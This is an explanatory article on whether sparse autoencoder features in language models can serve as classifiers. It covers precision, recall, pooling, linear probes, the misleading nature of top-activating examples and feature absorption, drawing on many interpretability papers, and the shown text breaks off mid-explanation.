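# Do Interpretability Features Work as Classifiers?

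## What a learned feature is and how it can act as a classifier

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents that activity using a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit is called a feature, or a "latent" in many papers. Many features seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or mentions of a living room.

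A feature fires when its activation rises above a threshold, usually zero. If a feature fires on exactly the inputs that contain its concept, meaning a property that a person can name, then it is a classifier for that concept, even though nobody trained it to be one. People can check this by labelling inputs and counting the feature's mistakes. The question gets its usual name from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2024. The note tested features on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons.

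### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Researchers often find that a direction in that space corresponds to a meaning, and that the meaning is more strongly present the further an activation lies along the direction. The dot product d·x measures how far the activation x lies along the direction d. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results.

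In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Most of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an older vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

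The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so few directions are in use at once. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in many directions.

Crowding isn't the only reason a neuron responds to several contexts. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Forcing a model to use few neurons at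 a time therefore doesn't make each neuron respond to only one context, so the team turned to decomposing models after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

The working assumption is that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. An SAE has to find the directions and the strengths together. In its standard form, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also use for their benchmark of SAEs on synthetic data, it has two steps:

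f = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

The first line is the encoder, which subtracts a fixed vector b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix E with one row per feature, and adds an offset c for each feature. The nonlinearity σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is f, the list of feature strengths. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of D) and adds everything up to give x̂, a reconstruction of x.

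Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets its weight. In the original design, S is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 norm. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely, and their largest had 131,072.

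Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores on each input, while BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of features that fire. L0 is the average number of features that fire on an input. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses an SAE for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. This SAE has 16,384 features and an L0 of 408, so about one feature in forty fires on a typical token.

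### One feature is a linear classifier

Take a single feature i out of the dictionary, and write eᵢ for its row of the encoder matrix. With ReLU, the feature fires exactly when

eᵢ·x > tᵢ, where tᵢ = eᵢ·b − cᵢ.

The feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and fires if the sum exceeds a cut-off. If activations had only two numbers, with weights eᵢ = (1, −1) and cut-off tᵢ = 1, the activation (3, 1) would score 2 and the feature would fire with strength 1. The activation (2, 2) would score 0 and the feature would not fire. The feature therefore fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, and JumpReLU only moves that boundary.

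Logistic regression, the standard simple method for training a classifier, produces a rule of the same form, but it fits the weights to labels, which record whether each input has the property. An SAE is trained without labels. Its loss doesn't penalise a feature for firing on text that lacks a concept or for failing to fire on text that has it, so any match with a human concept is a by-product of learning to reconstruct activations from a small number of features. Training also sets the cut-off to help reconstruction, and this may not be the cut-off that best separates the classes.

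In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that one ReLU feature can pick out a concept without error if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch or overlap the convex hull of all other examples. A convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains a set of points. Because a single feature has a flat boundary, it can't perfectly separate a concept whose examples sit in the middle of the others, though several features that must all fire together may still do so. The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds a perfect feature when one could exist.

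TopK features behave differently because they compete. A feature with a positive score stays inactive if k others score higher. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives each feature a more flexible region than half of the space, but fixes the number of active features for every input. It concludes that the choice of SAE partly determines which concepts can turn up at all. Still, flat boundaries are less restrictive than they sound, because the activation x comes out of many layers of computation. By the time x reaches the SAE, the inputs with a property that no list of words would capture may lie neatly on one side of a plane.

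### Counting the mistakes

Imagine 10,000 texts, 100 of which mention a living room, and a feature that seems to respond to living rooms. The table below, called a confusion matrix, uses invented counts.

| | Mentions a living room | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 200 |
| Feature is silent | 20 (false negatives) | 9,780 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
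| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, here 80 out of 200, or 0.40. Recall is the share of texts with the concept on which the feature fires, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Interpretability papers often call recall "sensitivity". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here. It is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so high recall alone doesn't produce a high F1. Accuracy is almost useless for rare concepts, since this feature is right on 98.6% of the texts and one that never fired would be right on 99%.

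AUC is calculated from scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that this area equals the chance defined above. Because AUC doesn't depend on any one cut-off, it suits comparisons between classifiers whose scores are on different scales.

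AUC can also make a feature look better than it is. If each firing is scored as 1 and each silence as 0, the feature in the table has an AUC of 0.89, although three in five of its firings are wrong. Precision depends on how rare the concept is, while AUC does not. If half of the 10,000 texts mentioned a living room and the feature kept the same error rates, its precision would rise from 0.40 to about 0.99, but its recall and AUC would not change. Many test sets have about as many positive as negative examples, which is almost never true of ordinary text.

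In statistics, "specificity" means the true-negative rate, the share of inputs without the concept on which the classifier does not fire. For the table, that is 9,780 out of 9,900, or 98.8%. In interpretability papers, the word usually means something close to precision. When Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a feature has high specificity, they meant that the context is usually present when the feature is on. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature fired, so the feature's specificity is 81% in their sense and at least 99.97% in the statistical sense. When a concept is rare, nearly any feature that seldom fires will have high statistical specificity.

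### From tokens to a whole text

A language model feature activates on individual tokens, but most labels, such as whether an email is spam, apply to whole texts. Classifying a text with a feature therefore requires a rule for combining its token scores into one score. This step is called pooling, and the choice of rule can change the result a good deal.

The simplest rule is to read only the last token. In a typical language model, each token's activation draws on the tokens before it, so the last one can carry a summary of the whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this rule on their 113 datasets in the main experiments of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. But the summary is compressed, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, and a feature that fires on the words "living room" may well be inactive by the final full stop.

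Taking the maximum over all tokens solves that problem, since one strong firing anywhere is enough. But it also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. A feature that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand, independently each time, would raise a false alarm on 63% of thousand-token texts. The evidence on which rule is better is mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of environmental, social and governance statements, got its best results from the last token on the environmental task and from the maximum on the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse in every comparison. This is weak evidence against the maximum, because the directions had been fitted at the last token and then applied to all the others, and that mismatch may explain the result.

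"Max pooling" also covers two different calculations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scores every token and takes the highest score. Other work first takes the maximum of each coordinate across the text, then scores the resulting vector. The order matters for maxima, though not for averages, because the second method combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that no token had. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly on raw activations. It makes more sense on feature strengths, because each coordinate then records one feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up each feature's strength over all tokens and records a 1 if the total exceeds 1, and a 0 otherwise.

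Attention pooling learns the rule from labelled examples. It fits two vectors, q and v. The second gives each token a score, v·xₜ, and the first decides how much that token counts:

score = Σₜ αₜ (v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. If q·xₜ is much larger for one token than for the others, the rule uses almost only that token, and if it is equal for all tokens, the rule takes the plain average. Fitting q requires labeled examples, so a classifier that uses this rule no longer has the advantage of needing no labels.

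### Linear probes and feature probes

The natural alternative to a feature is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Researchers run the model over labelled texts, save the activations, and use logistic regression to fit a weight vector w and an offset to predict the labels.

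A feature probe, which papers call an SAE probe, first passes the activations through the SAE, then fits the classifier to the feature strengths. Because a dictionary may hold a million features, Kantamneni and colleagues keep only the k features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. They then fit a logistic regression to those, mostly with k at 16 or 128. Tyagi and Heimersheim use the same method with k at 1,024. They note that because features don't share a scale, the method can select a feature with large values that separates the classes badly over one with small values that separates them well.

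Without the nonlinearity σ, the two kinds of probe would be nearly the same, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of x is itself a weighted sum of x. They differ because of the thresholds and the limit of k features. A linear probe can use any direction in the space, while a probe on one feature must use a direction from the dictionary. If the dictionary contains the right direction, the feature probe should need fewer examples to find it, which is what Kantamneni and colleagues initially hoped. If it doesn't, the restriction can only make the probe worse.

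Even with k set to 1, labels are still used to choose one feature from thousands of candidates and to set its cut-off. A good result therefore shows that the dictionary contains a good detector, but not that someone could have found it without labels.

### Three claims that sound like one

People who discuss features as classifiers tend to conflate three claims: that one feature detects a concept, that a weighted group of features predicts a label, and that a feature's description predicts when the feature fires. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

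The word "feature" suggests that a feature detects something. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test the simplest version of this claim by treating each feature as a yes-or-no classifier that outputs yes whenever the feature's strength is above zero. They use synthetic data whose true features they know. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cut-off to image features and compares the results with human labels.

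A feature can predict a label without detecting the concept behind it, because any cue that correlates with the label will do. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUC of 0.78, and it fired on strings of numbers. A group of features can combine many such cues without including any detector of the concept. Sometimes no single feature covers the concept, and predicting the label well takes several. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Neither would match the label well alone, but together they could match it exactly.

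A description is a short account of what a feature responds to, usually written by a language model that has seen the passages where the feature fires most strongly. To test a description, researchers give it to a person or another model and ask them to predict where the feature will fire. A feature can be a very good detector even when its description is bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the dictionary's descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

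The opposite mismatch is also possible. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a feature that fires on every tiger and every car. Someone looking for a tiger feature will find this one because it has perfect recall for tigers, but labeling it "tiger" leaves out all the cars.

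## Precision: does a feature fire only on its concept?

Researchers built SAEs to avoid polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, so when they evaluated features as detectors, they tested precision first. A feature that fires only in one rare context can't be mixing unrelated concepts, even if it misses many cases. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into showing that when a feature fires, its concept is present.

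### Scoring text by likelihood ratio

Measuring precision over millions of tokens takes a label for every token, far more than anyone could write by hand. Bricken and colleagues got round this by picking concepts that a formula can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, which is a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. For each concept they gave every string s a score:

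score(s) = log [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]

P(s | context) is the probability of the string in the chosen kind of text, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. The team treated DNA sequences as random draws from the letters A, T, C and G, so any particular five-letter sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If that sequence made up one in 10 million five-letter strings in the dataset (an invented figure), the ratio would be about 9,800 and the score about 9.2. A positive score means the string is more common in the context than in the whole dataset. The score is a proxy for a human label.

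The Arabic feature's precision was 81% overall, but it varied widely with activation. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Only 0.13% of all tokens were Arabic script, so even when the feature was barely active, a token was about 190 times as likely as average to be Arabic. The Hebrew feature behaved similarly, firing weakly on other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports the same pattern in a count of tokens at each activation level. Most of the tokens that activated one feature were apostrophes, particularly at the higher levels.

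The proxy is also sometimes wrong. It made the DNA feature look less precise than it was by giving many of its weak firings a negative DNA score. When the team read a random sample, nearly all the disagreements were DNA written in a form the proxy didn't cover, such as triplets separated by spaces. The base64 proxy made the opposite error, scoring hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, as base64 although a different feature responds to them. The correlation between feature and proxy was 0.38 for base64, compared with 0.74 for Arabic.

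Part of the trouble with base64 is that a string can have a positive score and still probably not be base64. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a string comes from the context is the likelihood ratio multiplied by how common the context is. The score turns positive when the ratio passes 1, but if the context makes up one token in 1,000, the ratio has to pass 500 before the string is more likely than not to belong to it. This matters for base64, which shares its letters with English, but hardly matters for Arabic, since a character either is Arabic script or isn't.

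### Grading by a language model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. A formula cannot identify a discussion of neuroscience, so they wrote a description of a feature and had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well the description matched the texts on which the feature fired.

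| Grade | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | Related to the passage but not near the token that activated the feature, or only vaguely related |
| 2 | Loosely related to the token, or related to the words near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |

Templeton and colleagues applied this grading to about 1,000 firings of each of four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The texts that caused strong firings all fitted the feature's description well. Weaker firings got lower grades. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

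The team chose the four features because they were easy to describe, so their grades don't represent the whole dictionary. A comparison of randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons is more informative, and the features scored higher there too. Converting these grades to precision requires deciding whether a 2 counts as a correct firing, which depends on how broad the description is. For example, a firing on the Brooklyn Bridge is correct if the description is "famous bridges" but not if it is "the Golden Gate Bridge".

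Later work changed the method in two ways. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model grade from 1 to 5 how consistent a feature's activating texts are, without a description fixed in advance. This makes high grades easier to get, because the model can choose a pattern to fit the texts it is grading. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) instead mixes in texts on which the feature doesn't fire and has a model use the feature's description to tell the two kinds apart, so an overly broad description scores lower.

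### Why weak firings are less precise

Some of the explanation is geometric. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of concept directions dⱼ, each of length 1 and with its own strength sⱼ, and that a feature's encoder row points exactly along its own concept's direction dᵢ. Leaving out the offsets, the feature's score is

dᵢ·x = sᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The first term is the concept itself. The second is interference from every other concept present, which vanishes only if all the directions are at right angles, and under superposition they can't be. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, 16,384 true features share 768 dimensions, and the average feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15. A neighbour present at strength 5, near the top of the range of average strengths in that data, therefore shifts the score by about 0.75, up or down. A score of 0.75 could easily be interference,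 but a score of 5 almost certainly means the concept is present. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary more, F1 fell for every type of SAE, because the weakest true firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

Templeton and colleagues offer explanations for weak firings other than noise. Activation strength might track the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak response to nearby landmarks would then be accurate, and would count as a false alarm only because the label is all-or-nothing. The feature's description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly on weak firings. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned a direction at a small angle to the right one. The right remedy depends on the explanation. A higher cut-off removes interference,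 but it discards information if activation strength measures how well a text fits the concept.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature from a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, that fired inside the documentation of Python code across the top 70% of its activation range but on all sorts of other text below that. They then trained dictionaries whose features could only be 0 or 1, so that no feature could fire weakly. They worked mostly with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.

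The typical feature became easier to interpret, but the binary dictionaries also contained more features that fired almost constantly, including one that was active on over half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. No feature in the ordinary dictionary used for comparison fired on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly higher. They suspect that the mixing can only be moved around, not removed, though they say they can't prove it. In a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, they found that the binary features still scored higher after weighting, with F1 scores of 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. But those results come from a single training run, so they don't settle the matter.

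### What a higher threshold gains and costs

If strong firings are more precise, ignoring the weak ones should raise precision but lower recall. The first row below shows the living-room feature from the confusion matrix, and the counts for higher cut-offs are again invented.

| Fires above | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
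| 2 | 60 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Raising the cut-off never improves recall. It usually improves precision, but it may not if an unrelated concept activates the feature as strongly as the right one does, because then no cut-off can separate the two.

The same trade-off appears when researchers choose how many features may fire at once (L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 on synthetic data in which 34 true features are active on average. Higher values gave better recall and worse precision, and no SAE exceeded an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same data averaged 0.98 precision and 0.97 recall, so the concepts were separable and the SAEs' lower scores came from the SAEs and their cut-offs.

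Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations down to zero could make the weak end of a feature's range more specific without much increase in the SAE's reconstruction error. A JumpReLU SAE does this by design, setting any activation below a feature's threshold to zero. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that, in one layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. The paper takes this as a sign that firing marks real engagement and not threshold noise. Few of these firings are borderline, but a feature can still be well above its threshold on text that doesn't involve its concept.

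Bricken and colleagues argue that weak firings matter less because they have less effect on the model's output. They weighted the Arabic feature's firings by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. This is a reasonable defence of the feature as part of an explanation of the model, but not as a classifier with its cut-off at zero, which counts every firing equally.

### Precision when the concept is rare

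Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If a share π of texts contain the concept, and the feature fires on a share r of those and a share a of the rest, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

A feature that fires on 90% of positive texts and 1% of negative ones has a precision of 0.90 / 0.91, or about 99%, on a test set with equal numbers of each. If the concept instead occurs once in 1,000 texts, then a million texts include 1,000 that contain it, and the feature fires on 900 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 texts. Its precision is then 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Raising precision to 90% without losing recall would require cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

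Arabic script is so rare that the Arabic feature's 81% precision means a firing multiplied the odds of Arabic script by about 3,300, compared with 90 in the example above. A precision of 81% on ordinary text can therefore be much harder to achieve than 99% on a balanced test.

F1 has the same problem because it includes precision. Quirke and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random ones where it didn't, so the resulting F1 describes text in which the feature fires on half the passages.

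### How top examples mislead

The quickest way to guess what a feature detects is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly. This in effect measures precision at a very strict cut-off. If a feature fires on 100,000 tokens in a dataset, the top 20 examples are only 0.02% of its firings, and precision is usually highest among the strongest activations.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. One AlexNet unit easily met this standard, since 59 of its top 60 images were monarch butterflies. But the full set of 721,536 images contained 1,241 monarchs, so a cut-off at the top 60 catches only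 5% of them, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the cut-off that maximises informedness, which is recall plus the true-negative rate minus 1. The unit scored 0.82, so it must have caught at least 82% of the butterflies. At that cut-off, about 99% of the images that activated the unit were of something else. They call this figure a false-alarm rate, but that term usually means the share of non-butterflies that activate the unit, which can't be above 18% here.

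The 99% looks high partly because informedness does not account for how rare monarchs were, with about 580 other images for each one. A unit that fired on every monarch and on just 1% of the other images would still be wrong in 85% of its firings. A fairer test is what share of the images in its class a unit can detect before its first false alarm. The best result for any hidden unit tested was 8%, which is poor. The team also checked units that another method had labelled bus detectors in two later networks. Buses made up less than 60% of the top 100 images for every one of these units, and one of the better ones was active on 99% of bus images and 49% of all other images.

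Top examples can also mislead in a second way, by showing a pattern that comes from the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran Google's language model BERT on four collections of sentences and read the ten from each that activated a neuron most. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that start with a date. In novels, its top sentences had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

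In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the direction means anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction in a given dataset tend to be near each other, and so have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences for the same direction can share a different theme in a new dataset. Annotators' readiness to see patterns adds to the effect.

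Some of the patterns in BERT's neurons were real. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's activation range for roughly a quarter of the neuron–word pairs tested. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than expected by chance. These figures may not apply to SAE features, which differ from BERT's neurons, but a pattern in an SAE feature should also be tested on more than one dataset.

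Bricken and colleagues guarded against the first problem by dividing each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampling from all of them. A team member scored 412 intervals without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Stronger intervals again fitted their interpretations better. This sampling shows how precision changes with activation strength, but a plain average over the intervals doesn't give the feature's overall precision, because the intervals contain different numbers of firings. If 98% of a feature's strong firings and 25% of its weak ones are correct, and it has nine weak firings for every strong one, its overall precision is 32%.

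## Recall: does a feature fire whenever its concept is present?

A feature's activating examples can reveal its false alarms but not its misses, because a text that the feature misses never appears among them. If a living-room feature didn't fire on French text, its examples would all be English sentences about living rooms, and reading more of them wouldn't reveal the misses.

Finding misses by reading texts where the feature doesn't fire is slow when the concept is rare. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a living room, and the feature fires on half of those texts and no others. Its precision is 100%. In a million texts, it doesn't fire on 999,500, and 500 of those mention a living room, so someone would have to read about 2,000 of them to find one miss. Measuring recall efficiently requires a supply of texts that contain the concept and were found without using the feature.

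### Filtering a dataset for the concept

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, published by Anthropic in July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson set out to measure recall for the four features that Templeton and colleagues had graded for precision. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated each snippet's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. The team kept the snippets rated at least 9 and counted a feature as detecting the concept if it fired anywhere in the snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

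Each of the three features failed to fire on most of the snippets. The brain-science feature didn't fire on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres regrowing in the central nervous system. The transit feature missed a question about when to bore a tunnel and when to blast it, and the tourist feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. The strong firings of these features had all fitted their descriptions, so the features had low recall despite high precision at the top of their range.

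Other features in the dictionary fired on more of the snippets, but they were often less specific. The one that fired on the most brain-science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, and the best one for transit was hard to interpret. The exception was tourist attractions, where a feature for the history of such places fired in every snippet rated 9 or above, though it missed some when the team lowered the threshold. Turner and colleagues also found features that fired in some of the places the original features missed, such as one that fired close to the word "brain", where the original feature often did not fire.

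A miss in this test may occur because the feature fails on the kind of text it detects, or because its description is broader than what it detects. The description "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds" covers many topics, and a feature could be completely reliable on just one of them. The difference matters a lot to someone judging whether the SAE has learned clean features, but hardly at all to someone who picks a feature by its description and wants to catch every text about neuroscience.

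### Testing a feature without a description

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions of them. They ran 2 million tokens of text through a model and, wherever a feature fired, cut out a snippet with ten tokens on either side. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the ten snippets with the strongest activations and five more from a random draw that favoured strong activations. They asked it to write new texts that kept what the snippets had in common and varied in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it fires.

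In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because such descriptions are sometimes too general.

The test covered only some of the features. A feature had to fire often enough in the 2 million tokens to supply 15 examples, which ruled out rare features. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its own snippets after they were shortened, and many features failed this because they depended on earlier context. These filters removed 51% of the features in dictionaries of about 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of about a million. They make the results easier to interpret, since a feature that doesn't fire on its own shortened examples would fail on any short text. But they favour common and simple features, and the recall of the rest is unknown.

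The main experiment used an SAE with a million features for Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those scored well. Tian and colleagues looked at the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use the feature's description to predict when it fires. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

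This is 6% of the interpretable features, though the paper describes it as "many interpretable features". Even so, the result shows that a feature can do well on every standard check and still miss most texts that contain its concept. Sensitivity and interpretability score were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

A low score could also mean that the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote didn't resemble the examples. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. They rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't just rating every text as a close match. The samples are small,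 and at least one of the paper's authors helped with the annotation, but the gap between 79% and 83% is far too small for poorly matched texts to explain the misses.

One flaw in the generated texts is that about 30% of them have five or fewer tokens before the word that should have activated the feature. Features failed more often on these texts. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and short lead-ins may explain three of those.

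These scores are far better than the ones Turner and colleagues found, but the two results don't conflict. The texts in the later test resemble examples on which the feature already fires, and most of those examples are the ones on which it fires most strongly. If a brain-science feature fired only on clinical trials, GPT-4.1-mini would be shown clinical trials and write more of them, and the feature could score 1.0 while missing the rest of neuroscience. The test measures how reliable a feature is on the kinds of text it already fires on. Someone who wants a classifier for a named concept also needs to know how much of the concept those kinds of text cover.

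Even on the kind of text it responds to, the average feature became less reliable as SAEs grew. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire and when they changed the 90% cut-off. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. At a fixed size, SAEs that let more features fire at once had higher sensitivity.

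### The feature that misses "short"

One cause of low recall is well understood. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it by studying a concept that is easy to label correctly, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter and recorded the activation at the word's token. Then they trained a linear probe for each letter and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. They repeated this for a large set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

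Most letters had one or two features that clearly stood out, but no SAE's features matched the probes' average F1. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Many letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50, while rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

Some misses come from feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several narrower features. One SAE had a feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. Each misses the other's words, and a probe that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one. These misses are fairly harmless, since anyone who reads the examples can see that the first feature covers only capitals.

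The "starts with S" feature in another SAE had a less obvious gap. It had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". The model could spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly. A different feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word fired instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether the "short" feature also carried information about the letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the activation as the main feature usually did. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. When the team first removed the S component from the feature's direction,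 switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the letter S from the "short" feature.

They call this feature absorption. The general feature stays silent where a more specific feature has taken over its work.

### Why training produces absorption

Training penalizes an SAE for every feature that fires, so one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Let g and w be perpendicular unit vectors, where g is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for everything else about the word "short". If we ignore the meanings of the other words, any other S word has the activation g, while "short" has g + w.

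The obvious dictionary has one feature for g and one for w. On "short", both fire with strength 1, and the decoder adds their directions to get g + w, which is exactly right.

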